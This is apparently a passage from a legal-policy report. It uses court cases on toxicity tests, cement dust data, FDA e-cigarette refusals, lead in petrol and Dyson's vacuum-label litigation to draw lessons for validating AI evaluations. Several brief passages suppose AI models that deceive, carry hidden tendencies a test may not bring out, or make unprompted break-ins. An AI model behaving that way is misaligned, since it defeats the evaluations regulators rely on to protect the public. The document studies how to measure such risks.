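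Part of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning applies to any pass mark with self-certification, whatever words the statute uses. The court worried about a company that certifies its own product, faces penalties if the government disagrees, and cannot tell in advance whether the government's test will match its own. Under ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, a developer could argue that an agency acted against its own evidence if it knew that its test gave inconsistent results and used it anyway. That argument is weaker than Chrysler's. A judge could accept "the best available" test as a reasonable answer to a new danger, especially after *Baltimore Gas*, and leave the agency to improve it over time. If a legislature wrote the test into the statute itself, a developer could not make this argument.

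Fair notice applies more readily to other laws because it comes from the Constitution. Due process was enough for General Electric to win its earlier case under a chemicals law, though the 1998 judges also relied on the car safety Act. But fair notice protects a company only until the agency publishes the missing detail, and it does not require the detail to be sensible. The objectivity requirement does not require this either, so the 1972 court could strike down the dummy without asking whether it behaved like a human body. An EU court did consider that kind of question when it annulled the energy labels for vacuum cleaners, whose test was repeatable but used an empty dust container.

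## Water toxicity tests with known error rates

Tests that use live organisms to check whether waste water is poisonous have a random element, as AI evaluations do, so they would fail a literal reading of the 1972 Chrysler definition of an objective test. In *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keep such tests, although the agency accepted that they would sometimes be wrong. The Clean Water Act does not require tests to be "objective", so the court applied ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. EPA won largely because it had measured how often its tests were wrong.

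### Water fleas, minnows and algae

The Clean Water Act prohibits factories and sewage works from discharging pollutants without a permit. Some permit limits cover a single chemical, such as mercury. But wastewater (effluent) can contain chemicals that are harmful in combination, even if each is within its own limit. States therefore forbid toxic pollutants "in toxic amounts", and whole effluent toxicity tests measure compliance with that broader ban.

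A laboratory typically prepares the effluent at five concentrations, plus a control of clean water, and puts water fleas, young fish or algae into four to ten containers of each. Acute tests count deaths over one to four days, while chronic tests run for up to nine days and also measure growth or reproduction. The laboratory then checks whether the organisms in the effluent did worse than those in clean water by more than chance would explain. One common result is the highest concentration that causes no detectable harm, given as a percentage of effluent. EPA divides 100 by that percentage to get toxic units, so a result of 25% equals 4 units.

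EPA approved the tests in 1995, and industry groups and municipal dischargers sued. They argued that living organisms vary too much to be used in a test that can put a company in breach of its permit. They had some evidence from the paper industry's study, NCASI's *Precision of the EPA Seven Day Ceriodaphnia Dubia Survival and Reproduction Test*, in which eleven laboratories planned 116 water flea tests and validly completed only 56% of them.

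### The study in 55 laboratories

EPA settled the case in 1998 by agreeing to evaluate the test methods. It invited peer review and public comment on the draft study plan before finalizing it in June 1999. It then sent samples to 55 laboratories. The sewage agencies' association, one of the challengers, had recommended 44 of them. Some samples were blanks that contained nothing toxic. Others contained a known poison, real effluent, or water from a natural source. The laboratories did not know which samples were blanks.

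The blanks gave a false positive rate, meaning how often a test finds toxicity in harmless water. The other samples showed how far results varied within and between laboratories. EPA expressed that variation as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2002) reported these results for the ten methods it kept:

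| Method | Tests completed successfully | False positives | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flea survival and reproduction | 82.0% | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| Minnow larval survival and growth | 98.0% | 4.35% | 20.9% |
| Green alga growth | 63.6% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Seven other methods | 94.4–100% | 0% | 10.5–43.8% |

Only 2 of 150 valid tests on blanks, or 1.3%, found toxicity. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the 3.7% and 4.35% figures each appear to rest on a single false alarm, in 27 and 23 tests respectively. A minnow test with a true false positive rate of 10% would produce at most one false alarm in 23 tests about 32% of the time.

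The study also led EPA to require a chemical called EDTA in the nutrient solution for the alga test. Adding EDTA reduced the test's false positive rate from 33.3% to zero and its coefficient of variation from 58.5% to 34.3%. EPA also warned that EDTA can hide the toxicity of metals. Freezing the prompts of an AI test carries a similar risk of hiding problems.

### Why the court accepted an imperfect test

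The dischargers mainly argued that EPA had ignored the criteria for a sound test, including accuracy, that it had itself set out in a 1988 report to Congress. AMSA's *Legal Perspectives* (2002), the newsletter of the sewage agencies' association, opened with EPA's admission that the usual procedures for measuring accuracy do not work for these tests.

The D.C. Circuit split accuracy into precision, which is how closely repeated results agree, and bias, which is how far the average result lies from the true value. A chemist can check an instrument for bias by testing pure water with a known amount of mercury added, but nobody can prepare a known amount of toxicity, because toxicity is defined by the test itself. The court accepted that bias was therefore impossible to measure and held that EPA had to show the test's validity in other ways. AI evaluations have the same problem, since there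 is no independently known true score to compare with a model's result on, for example, a cyber evaluation. The ruling is a good precedent for regulating a property defined by its test, but only if the agency can show that the test is precise and that its results are relevant to real-world conditions.

EPA and the dischargers reached very different estimates of the tests' precision from essentially the same data. For one set of samples, EPA calculated a coefficient of variation of about 0.43, within the range of the chemical tests it already used. The dischargers calculated 1.47 because they had first converted the results into toxic units. For example, if four laboratories report 50% and a fifth reports 10%, the average is 42, the standard deviation is 16, and the coefficient is 0.38. In toxic units, the same results are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, and the coefficient is 0.89.

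The court held that EPA was right to use the original percentages. Its reasoning is less convincing for a discharger whose permit sets the limit in toxic units, because that discharger's compliance is measured on the more variable scale. AI scores can also look more or less variable depending on the units, so an agency should choose its scale before it sees the data and explain its choice.

The parties disagreed about what counts as a false positive. The dischargers claimed rates of 12.5% to 56% because they counted every result above the median for its sample. But up to half of all results lie above the median however good the test is. Their more serious underlying worry was that a company with a limit of 3 units might usually score 2 but occasionally 4, and so break its permit by chance. The court treated this as a question of precision and pointed out that chance also lets some real violators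 pass. It cited EPA's *Understanding and Accounting for Method Variability in Whole Effluent Toxicity Applications* (2000) for the agency's chosen balance of at most 5% false positives and up to 20% false negatives (toxic samples that pass).

The court then considered whether the tests worked outside EPA's own laboratories and said that more than 90% of laboratories had completed them properly. That is true only as an average across the ten methods. Two of the challenged tests, water flea reproduction and alga growth, had rates of 82% and 63.6%. EPA blamed the first rate on a few laboratories, which may have had unhealthy fleas, and the second partly on laboratories new to EDTA. The judges did not discuss either explanation.

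The court required evidence that the tests were representative, meaning that harm in the laboratory predicts harm in a river. EPA had years of studies showing this link, including some from the western states whose waters the dischargers said were different. The court thought it unrealistic to demand a study of every stream. It asked for a "rational relationship" between the measurement and real conditions, and let states adjust their limits to local waters.

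The dischargers also argued that the tests had to meet the standard for scientific evidence at trial. The court disagreed, because that standard governs what a jury may hear, not how an agency writes its methods. It added that EPA could not ignore its own criteria without explanation. An agency that regulates AI and publishes advice on good evaluations should therefore expect challengers to hold its tests to that advice.

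### What a discharger can still argue

The D.C. Circuit approved the methods, but a company facing enforcement can still argue that its own result was wrong. It can't challenge the method itself at that stage, because the Clean Water Act requires companies to bring that challenge when EPA issues the rule. The court rejected the claim that this denied due process, because dischargers could attack the method in the lawsuit it was deciding. A company can also contest the limit in its own permit. AMSA, the sewage agencies' association, lost the case but told its members in *Legal Alert 04-11* (2004) that the opinion offered them helpful guidance.

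EPA's policy also gives dischargers some protection. When a single test failure causes no known harm, the agency suggests more testing and does not recommend a civil penalty as the first response. In the 1972 Chrysler case, a promise of lenient enforcement didn't save the standard. The toxicity tests did not depend on leniency, because EPA had evidence that they were reliable enough and a discharger could dispute a bad result.

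### Twelve tests a year

A small error rate grows quickly when a company has to repeat a test. If harmless effluent has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a rule that fined companies for a single failure in twelve monthly tests would penalise about 46% of blameless dischargers every year. At the 1.3% rate that EPA observed in its study, it would penalise about 15%. An AI developer that ran twenty different safety tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of failing at least one.

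Even with a 5% false positive rate, more than half of a test's failures can be false if few companies discharge toxic water. Suppose 1,000 companies each take one test and 50 of them discharge toxic water. With a 20% false negative rate, the test catches 40 of the 50. It also fails about 48 of the 950 companies whose water is harmless. Dangerous AI models may also be rare among those tested, in which case most failures on an AI test with similar error rates could be false.

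One remedy is to test again after any failure and impose a penalty only if both tests fail. The chance that harmless water fails both is 0.25% a month, or about 3% over a year. The chance of catching a toxic discharge in any one month falls from 80% to 64%, but the chance of catching it within three months is about 95% if the discharge continues. This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. If a laboratory's water fleas are sick, or an AI evaluation has a faulty scoring script, the second test may repeat the mistake. The second test should therefore use a different laboratory.

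Another remedy is a stricter statistical cutoff. Some commenters asked EPA to lower the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, which would have cut the annual risk of a false failure from 46% to about 11%. EPA refused because the change would have let more toxic discharges pass. An AI regulator worried about a catastrophic release might tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous model. A court would probably accept that choice if the regulator explained it, but automatic penalties for a single failure would then be much harder to defend.

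### Test data known only to the agency

Nobody can criticise an error rate without seeing how the agency arrived at it. The D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) involved an agency that disclosed its tests late. In 1971 EPA limited dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It based the limit partly on tests at two existing plants, but gave manufacturers the full details only in April 1972, four months after adopting the rule.

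Ralph Striker, an engineer, reviewed the data and concluded that one measurement of 0.202 pounds was "grossly erroneous" and should have been about 0.404, well above the limit. The court returned the case to EPA so that the agency could consider his analysis. EPA added the analysis to the file but did not respond to it.

The court held that the late disclosure and the silence were a "critical defect". An agency doesn't have to answer every complaint, but it must respond when a critic shows why an error could have changed the result. The judges also found fault with the tests themselves:

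- EPA had not estimated how far a prediction from so few tests might be wrong.
- No sample at the first plant had lasted longer than 30 minutes, but the rule judged manufacturers on two-hour averages.
- The rule also limited how opaque the smoke could be, as judged by eye. In one trial, six trained inspectors looked at a plume with zero opacity, and three of them rated it above 20%.

The last problem most resembles an AI evaluation in which people grade the model's conduct. The court told EPA to show that human observers could judge 10% opacity with reasonable accuracy, but it did not forbid using them. An agency regulating AI could check its graders' accuracy by giving them transcripts whose correct grades it already knows.

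The court sent the rule back to EPA without striking it down. EPA answered the criticisms, and the court upheld the standards in May 1975, according to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

The legal basis for the disclosure duty is disputed. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges generally may not add to the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act (Brooker 2016, *Taking the Path Less Travelled*). The D.C. Circuit kept enforcing *Portland Cement* anyway, including against the Federal Communications Commission in 2008. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in that case that the doctrine stood on a "shaky legal foundation". Brooker proposes that companies instead request the data under the Freedom of Information Act. This would work less well for a secret AI test, because the Act exempts trade secrets and a private evaluator may own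 the questions.

### A comparable record for an AI evaluation

An agency that wanted to put an AI evaluation into a rule could copy much of what EPA did. It could publish the method and separate required steps from recommended ones, as EPA did in its manuals. It could also give several laboratories the same set of models without telling them which model was which.

In a capability test, a model too weak to do the task can serve as the blank, and a model that has already demonstrated the skill can serve as the known poison. Blanks are harder to find for propensities, because nobody can be sure that a model never deceives. Evaluators could instead use a simple program that always behaves honestly as the blank, and a model trained to misbehave as the known poison. These controls would show whether the scoring works, but not whether the test situation brings out a hidden tendency.

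The agency would then publish both kinds of error rate and answer the comments. EPA received 38 sets of comments from laboratories, regulators, industry, sewage works and consultants, and made several changes in response. One was a requirement to repeat some tests whose results were too variable to rely on. EPA estimated that its changes would cost permit holders just under $4 million a year in total.

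Two parts of EPA's validation process would be difficult to repeat for AI. EPA withdrew two of its twelve methods from nationwide use because it could not find six qualified laboratories for each, and few organisations may be able to run a dangerous-capability evaluation safely. The process also took three years from the draft study plan to the EPA (2001) report. Water fleas hardly changed in that time, but a cyber evaluation validated over three years could be too easy for the models on sale by the end. An agency regulating AI would have to validate the method on a range of models and check it again whenever new models scored outside that range.

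## E-cigarette applications: evidence demands without a fixed test

An agency that cannot validate a test quickly enough might try to regulate without one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates e-cigarettes this way. Companies need its permission to sell them, and no test score guarantees approval. FDA refused applications for about a million flavoured products because they lacked types of evidence that its own guidance had suggested might not be necessary. In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that FDA had unlawfully changed its position.

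### "Appropriate for the protection of the public health"

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bans the sale of new tobacco products without FDA's authorisation, and in 2016 FDA brought e-cigarettes under the ban. FDA "shall deny" an application unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" (quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, 2026). FDA must weigh risks and benefits for the whole population, including how likely tobacco users are to stop and non-users to start.

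The Act does not say how to weigh one effect against the other. If a mango-flavoured liquid would help 10,000 smokers quit and lead 2,000 teenagers to start using nicotine, FDA has to judge whether that is acceptable. It has declined to write a list of criteria that every product must meet, and says it assesses each application individually.

### What FDA told applicants

Oldham (2024), in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, wrote the Fifth Circuit's majority opinion for the companies and traced FDA's advice step by step:

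- At a public meeting in October 2018, FDA said that "no specific studies are required" and that existing data might be enough.
- Its June 2019 guidance said that it did not, in general, expect applicants to need long-term studies. Observational studies, as well as randomised trials, could address whether smokers quit.
- A proposed rule in September 2019 repeated the point about long-term studies, meaning those of about six months or more. It also called marketing plans "critical", because they would show how a company meant to keep its product away from children.
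- In January 2020, FDA said that it would concentrate enforcement on flavoured cartridges, which teenagers can easily hide. That policy did not cover bottled liquids for refillable devices.

Triton Distribution (the trading name of Wages and White Lion Investments) and Vapetasia sold bottled e-cigarette liquids and applied by the deadline of 9 September 2020. They submitted published studies of e-cigarettes in general, surveys of users at a single point in time, and plans to sell only through age-restricted shops and websites. They did not run new long-term studies of their own flavours.

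### A million refusals

On 26 August 2021, FDA announced that it had refused about 55,000 flavoured products, and within just over two weeks the total reached 946,000. The agency reasoned that flavours attract teenagers, so a flavoured product must help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one does. A company could show this with a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns smokers to one product or the other, or a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. FDA would accept other evidence only if it "reliably and robustly" measured how far smokers switched or cut down over time.

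Triton and Vapetasia asked for time to do the studies. FDA refused their applications in mid-September without responding to the request. It also said it had not evaluated their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

The Fifth Circuit set the refusals aside by ten votes to six. Oldham wrote that FDA had sent the companies on a "wild goose chase". He held that FDA had changed its requirements without admitting it, penalised companies for relying on the old ones, and denied them fair notice, which he illustrated with the 1998 Chrysler case. The National Law Review reported that five other federal appeals courts had sided with FDA and that only the Eleventh Circuit had also ruled against it.

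### The change-in-position doctrine

Under the change-in-position doctrine, a court first asks whether an agency departed from an earlier position. If it did, the agency must have shown that it knew it was changing course, given good reasons, and taken account of "serious reliance interests", such as investments that people made because of the old policy. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better.

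FDA won largely on the first question. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*, Justice Alito's opinion faulted the Fifth Circuit for reading too much into ambiguous guidance full of caveats. FDA had said that companies would not generally need long-term studies, but it had never promised to approve an application based on surveys alone.

The companies also complained that nobody had told them to compare their flavours with tobacco flavour. The Court relied on the statute, calling the decision whether a product is "appropriate" an "inherently comparative judgment", in a passage the Fifth Circuit later quoted. The Court also rejected the companies' point about cartridges and bottles. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court as saying that a belief about how an agency will use its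 enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. FDA also had reason to worry about other products, because teenagers had moved to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavours after it acted against cartridges.

Howe (2025), in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, describes a small disagreement among the justices. Justice Alito suggested that FDA had been gradually working out its final position. Justice Sotomayor replied that it had kept to its statutory duty throughout and had only been flexible about the form of the evidence. On either view, FDA did not have to decide exactly what evidence it wanted before the applications arrived.

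The caveats that protected FDA in court also made its advice less useful to applicants. Suppose an AI regulator announced that a score below 50 on a named evaluation would be enough for approval, then refused a model that scored 40. It would clearly have changed its position and would have to justify the change. If it had promised only to consider "all relevant evidence," it would have much less to explain. An agency that revises precise criteria is therefore easier to challenge for changing its position than one that revises vague criteria.

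### The unread marketing plans

The Supreme Court did not excuse FDA for ignoring the marketing plans. FDA had argued that reading them would have made no difference, and the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to disregard harmless errors. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the justices found that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong standard to reject that argument and sent the case back. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies, describes the remaining question in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) as whether the error was harmless because FDA had read other companies' nearly identical plans and still refused their applications.

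As of August 2026, the Fifth Circuit does not appear to have answered that question in Triton's own case. An AI regulator that asked for a safety plan and then refused to approve a model without reading the plan would face the same argument.

### A new attack on the evidence demand

Other manufacturers kept suing, and in *VDX Distro v. FDA* (2026) the Fifth Circuit ruled for the agency. The company argued that FDA's demand for comparative studies was a "tobacco product standard", which the Act requires FDA to adopt through public rulemaking. The court disagreed because applicants could conceivably satisfy the demand in several ways.

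In August 2026, a different panel of the same court ruled against FDA in *NicQuid*. After the Supreme Court's decision, the manufacturers had dropped their claims about fruit, candy and dessert flavours, leaving those about menthol, tobacco-flavoured and nicotine-free products. They argued that FDA's evidence demand was a binding general rule, so the Administrative Procedure Act required FDA to take public comments before imposing it. The Supreme Court had expressly left that issue open.

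The panel asked whether the demand imposed obligations on companies and whether it left FDA's staff free to decide otherwise. It concluded that the staff had no real choice, citing more than a million refusals and internal memos from 2022 that extended the demand to menthol. FDA replied that agencies may develop policy case by case, as the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). The panel answered that this freedom is for problems that are unforeseen, unfamiliar or too varied for a general rule, and that FDA could hardly claim inexperience after six million applications. It also doubted that an agency could ever create a binding rule through informal licensing decisions like these.

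That last point is broad, and other appeals courts need not accept it. The two Fifth Circuit panels also described the same demand differently, as flexible in *VDX Distro* and as a rigid requirement in *NicQuid*. Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the manufacturers, acknowledges in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the ruling does not let them sell anything. FDA may still consider comparative evidence, and it may adopt the same demand again after taking comments.

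### An open standard that survived

The Supreme Court's ruling counts against the claim that objective, reproducible criteria survive challenge more easily. FDA applied a broad judgment about public health, with no pass mark or fixed test, and won unanimously on the central issue. Two features of the law helped. Congress had written the standard, so FDA did not have to defend it as its own. The applicants carried the burden of proof, so FDA only had to find their evidence insufficient, not prove that flavoured liquids do more harm than good.

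The case is limited evidence against the claim. The companies did not ask the justices to strike down the statutory standard as vague, and the evidence FDA found missing was of a conventional kind, a controlled comparison that another research team could repeat. A regulator would have a harder time defending its decision if it refused an AI model because an official found it "untrustworthy" and named no evidence that would change the official's mind.

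*NicQuid* makes it procedurally harder for a regulator to demand specific evidence. A regulator that judges each model individually can start from the statute alone. But if its staff refuse every model that lacks a particular evaluation, a court may treat that requirement as a rule that should have been open to public comment. The regulator can avoid this by taking comments first, but that slows down every change to the test.

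### Lead in petrol

Courts can also uphold an open-ended judgment when the agency has the burden of proof. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Additive makers and refiners challenged the order in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976).

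Nobody disputed that high concentrations of lead are toxic, that people absorb lead from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood is the same whatever its source, so researchers could not isolate the harm done by cars. EPA had concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify how much airborne lead was dangerous, and it relied on the contribution of car exhaust to people's total exposure.

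The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The court upheld the rule 5–4. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm may justify action as much as a large chance of a lesser one. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 poisonings and a 50% chance of 200 both mean 100 expected poisonings. Wright drew on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court had ordered a company to stop, within a reasonable time, putting asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, although it was unproved that drinking the waste caused cancer.

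The D.C. Circuit attached conditions to this freedom:

- *The statute must be precautionary.* Another section of the Clean Air Act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, and the court read that wording as requiring actual harm.
- *The risk must be large enough for the harm in question.* EPA had found a "significant" risk, especially to city children, which was more than the Lake Superior case had required.
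- *The agency must consider all the relevant evidence.* The Act also required EPA to consider other feasible ways of meeting emission standards. EPA's final report on health discussed studies on both sides.
- *The agency must explain itself.* Judgments about risk needed "adequate reasons and explanations". Questions of fact, such as whether lead damages a car's emission controls, still needed factual support.

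The vote was close, and a three-judge panel had earlier set the rule aside. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the decision in Environmental Law Reporter, argued that Wright could fit such an uncertain prediction into normal judicial review only by playing down how unusual it was. Wright also gave great weight to EPA's own reading of "will endanger", which courts no longer do after *Loper Bright*, though he found support for EPA's reading in the ordinary meaning of the words as well.

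*Ethyl* is most useful to an AI regulator that has worrying but incomplete evidence about a model's propensities. If Congress authorised action against models that "endanger" the public, the regulator could argue that a modest chance of a catastrophe was enough to act on, but it would still have to show why the chance was more than theoretical.

### Who has to prove what

A missing study counts against the company under the tobacco law but against the agency under the clean air law, because the two statutes put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Congress made the agency's task easier, though, by asking for proof of danger instead of proof of harm.

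Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal for AI because evaluators find it hard to show that a model will not do something. Suppose a legislature allows at most one unprompted break-in per 1,000 runs of a test, and a developer runs the test 300 times and sees none. A model that breaks in at exactly the permitted rate would have no break-ins in 300 runs about 74% of the time, and one that breaks in five times as often would have none about 22% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a break-in. With only 300, the regulator can refuse the model if the developer must prove safety, but if the regulator must prove danger, it has no evidence from the test and the model goes on sale.

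A licensing rule therefore lets a regulator act on weak science, including the weak science of propensities, with less risk of losing in court. It also burdens developers of harmless models, who may be unable to prove at any reasonable expense that their models are harmless. Unlike e-cigarette makers, AI developers could argue that their product's output is speech, and American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require official permission to speak. Federal review of AI models before release is voluntary, so courts have not had to decide how far that argument would limit licensing.

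Legislatures can also divide the burden of proof. The regulator might have to show only that a model scored above a stated level on a capability test, and the developer would then have to prove that the model was safe to release. The regulator would use the test only as evidence of danger, and the developer would have to address the harder question of what the model tends to do.

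## Vacuum cleaner labels: a repeatable test that missed real use

The European Commission lost in court over its energy labels for vacuum cleaners even though laboratories could repeat its test, whereas FDA won without a fixed test. The law required the labels to reflect energy consumption during use, but the Commission tested the machines with empty dust containers. Dyson, a British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, spent five years getting the rule annulled and almost five more trying unsuccessfully to get compensation.

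### The test with an empty receptacle

Directive 2010/30 governed EU energy labels, which grade products on a scale from A to G. It let the Commission set the details for each product in "delegated acts", which are rules that supplement a law under a power granted by that law. Under Article 10, the information on consumption "during use" had to help buyers make better decisions, and the Commission had to specify how to measure that consumption.

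The Commission used this power in May 2013 to adopt Delegated Regulation 665/2013. From 1 September 2014, every new mains vacuum cleaner needed a label grading its energy efficiency, its cleaning performance (how much dust it picks up) and its dust re-emission (how much it blows back out). The regulation required "reliable, accurate and reproducible" measurements. Laboratories started the suction tests with an empty dust receptacle (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dyson Ltd and Others v European Commission*, 2024).

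The pores of a dust bag clog as it fills, and the machine loses suction. Dyson's "cyclonic" machines have no bag, and the company said that they worked as well loaded as empty, which the Commission did not dispute. If so, the test was accurate for Dyson's machines but overstated the performance of its competitors' machines. Dyson had sent the Commission a comparison of 80 vacuum cleaners in September 2012. The Commission kept the test on empty machines but committed to considering, within five years, whether testing them partly loaded was feasible.

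### Dyson's first defeat

Dyson sued in the General Court, the EU's lower court, in October 2013. It could sue directly because a delegated regulation does not count as legislation under the EU treaties.

In *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), the General Court of the European Union accepted that dust reduces a vacuum cleaner's suction and efficiency. But it held that the Commission could not have used a test with machines loaded with dust, because no such test was reliable, accurate and reproducible. Dyson had the burden of proof and had not shown that different laboratories would get the same results from a single sample. The court applied the lenient standard of manifest error. It also rejected Dyson's discrimination claim because, without a reproducible loaded test, the Commission could treat bagged and bagless machines alike.

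Had this ruling stood, a regulator could have defended almost any repeatable test by pointing out that the realistic ones were not ready.

### The limits of a delegated power

The EU's highest court set that ruling aside. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017) first criticised how the General Court had handled the evidence. Dyson had relied on a loaded test from Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical equipment, and had cited several laboratory tests of this method. The General Court had wrongly said that Dyson cited only one.

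That mistake alone would not have mattered, because the General Court had demanded "circular" tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample, and the Cenelec method had not gone through them. But Dyson had argued that the method was reproducible anyway, citing Cenelec's own procedures, a report from an accredited laboratory and a statement by an employee who had helped develop the method. The General Court had not explained why this evidence was insufficient.

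A second mistake mattered more. The General Court had treated Dyson's complaint as one of manifest error. Dyson had actually argued that the Commission had no power to choose this test at all. The Court of Justice held that these are separate questions with different standards of review, and that a court must settle the limits of the power before it defers to any technical choice. It then worked out those limits itself:

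1. Under Article 290 TFEU, the legislature may let the Commission supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law.
2. A part is essential if it requires a political choice that belongs to the legislature.
3. The directive's central aim was to tell buyers how much energy products consume during use, so that they could choose efficient ones. That requirement was therefore essential.
4. "During use" means the actual conditions of use.
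5. The Commission therefore had to measure performance in conditions "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with the receptacle filled to a certain level.

The Commission's expertise made no difference to any of these steps, because they all concern the meaning of a law. The court qualified the fifth step by adding that the Commission also had to take account of the scientific validity of the results and the accuracy of the information given to consumers. It sent the case back to the General Court because nobody had yet properly decided whether the loaded test was reproducible.

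### A case against a competitor

While that case was pending, the same court decided another of Dyson's lawsuits. Dyson had sued BSH, a competitor that sells bagged machines, in Belgium, arguing that BSH's A-rated labels misled buyers because nothing told them the machines were tested with an empty bag. In *Dyson* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that leaving out the test conditions was not a "misleading omission" under EU consumer law, because the regulation listed everything the label had to contain and prohibited manufacturers from adding them.

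BSH could still be liable for its extra stickers, such as "AAAA Best rated", if the Belgian court found them likely to mislead. But a company that reported the official test result on the official label was not responsible for flaws in the test. Dyson's remaining remedy was to have the regulation annulled.

### Annulment

Dyson won its case on 8 November 2018. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union read the 2017 ruling as setting two conditions for any test. The laboratory had to fill the receptacle to a certain level, and the method had to produce scientifically valid results and accurate information. The Commission's test plainly failed the first condition, so the court did not consider the second.

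The Commission had argued that, according to all of Cenelec's studies, only the empty test gave comparable results between laboratories. The judges answered that if no loaded test was good enough, the Commission could have proposed amending the directive, but it could not replace the measurement the law required with one that was easier to repeat.

This reading is strict, because under it no label could be lawful until a valid loaded test existed. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 ruling, in which the Court of Justice sent the case back to find out whether the loaded test was reproducible. That would not matter if an empty test was unlawful anyway. The judgment could also mean that the Commission had to get as close to real use as valid measurement allowed, so testing with an empty receptacle might have been lawful if nothing better worked. The judgment became final without resolving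 the point.

The General Court annulled the entire regulation because all the information on the label depended on the empty-receptacle method. In the first Chrysler case, the crash dummy had been easier to separate from the rest of the standard.

The vacuum cleaner labels lost their legal basis in January 2019. EEB's *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018) quotes Chris Spiliotopoulos, a campaigner for efficient products, who had expected the EU's vacuum cleaner rules to save 19 terawatt hours of electricity a year by 2020. That figure overstates the loss, because it includes savings from separate design requirements that Dyson did not challenge in this case. Still, Courthouse News reported that vacuum cleaners remained exempt from labelling when the EU introduced new labels for other products in 2021.

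### Why the Commission did not have to pay

Dyson then claimed €176.1 million from the Commission, or €127.1 million if the court assumed that a lawful label would have used a loaded test. The General Court dismissed the claim in December 2021.

The EU must compensate a company only if the broken rule was meant to give rights to individuals, the breach was "sufficiently serious", and the breach directly caused real damage. In *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), the General Court of the European Union explained that a breach is serious enough if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. The judges consider whether an ordinarily careful authority might have made the same mistake, how complex the subject was, and how clear the law was.

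In an annulment case, the court decides only whether the Commission exceeded its powers, so the Commission's reasons for doing so are irrelevant. In a damages case, those reasons are central. The court annulled the regulation in 2018 despite doubts about the loaded test, but three years later it found that those doubts were enough to excuse the Commission.

The judges had good evidence of those doubts. The Cenelec method never defined a "loaded" receptacle. The tester fed in dust until any one of these things happened:

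- an indicator on the machine showed that the receptacle needed emptying,
- the pressure inside the machine had dropped by 40%, or
- the tester had used 100 grams of dust per litre of the receptacle's usable volume.

Two machines could therefore stop at very different levels. The method could show how one machine's performance declined as it filled, but it could not reliably rank different machines, which is the purpose of a label. A note in the standard said that the method did not represent a specific point of filling.

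Later evidence supported the Commission too. In 2019 Cenelec reported that results became harder to reproduce as laboratories added more dust. It also found that energy consumption tended to fall as the amount of dust grew, whereas the Belgian court in the BSH case had understood that clogged bags made motors work harder, so it is unclear how badly the empty test had misled buyers. The General Court accepted that it had to judge the Commission by the circumstances of 2013, and used this evidence only to confirm that the technical difficulties were real.

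Dyson says on its website that it tests its own machines on dog biscuits and Cheerios, and complains that the EU tests washing machines, ovens and dishwashers full, but not vacuum cleaners. The judges answered that the difficulties were specific to vacuum cleaners. Dyson also pointed out that the Commission had used the same Cenelec method in its design rules for vacuum cleaners. But those rules used it to check whether a motor lasted longer than a set minimum, which does not require comparing dust pick-up with energy consumption.

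Dyson's third reply was that the Commission should have asked for a change in the law, as the 2018 judgment had suggested. The judges noted that the Commission's power ran for five years at a time, so it could not wait indefinitely for Cenelec, and that neither the Parliament nor the Council had objected to the regulation. This is their least convincing answer, because the deadline explains why the Commission did not wait for a better test, but not why it published a label that the directive did not allow.

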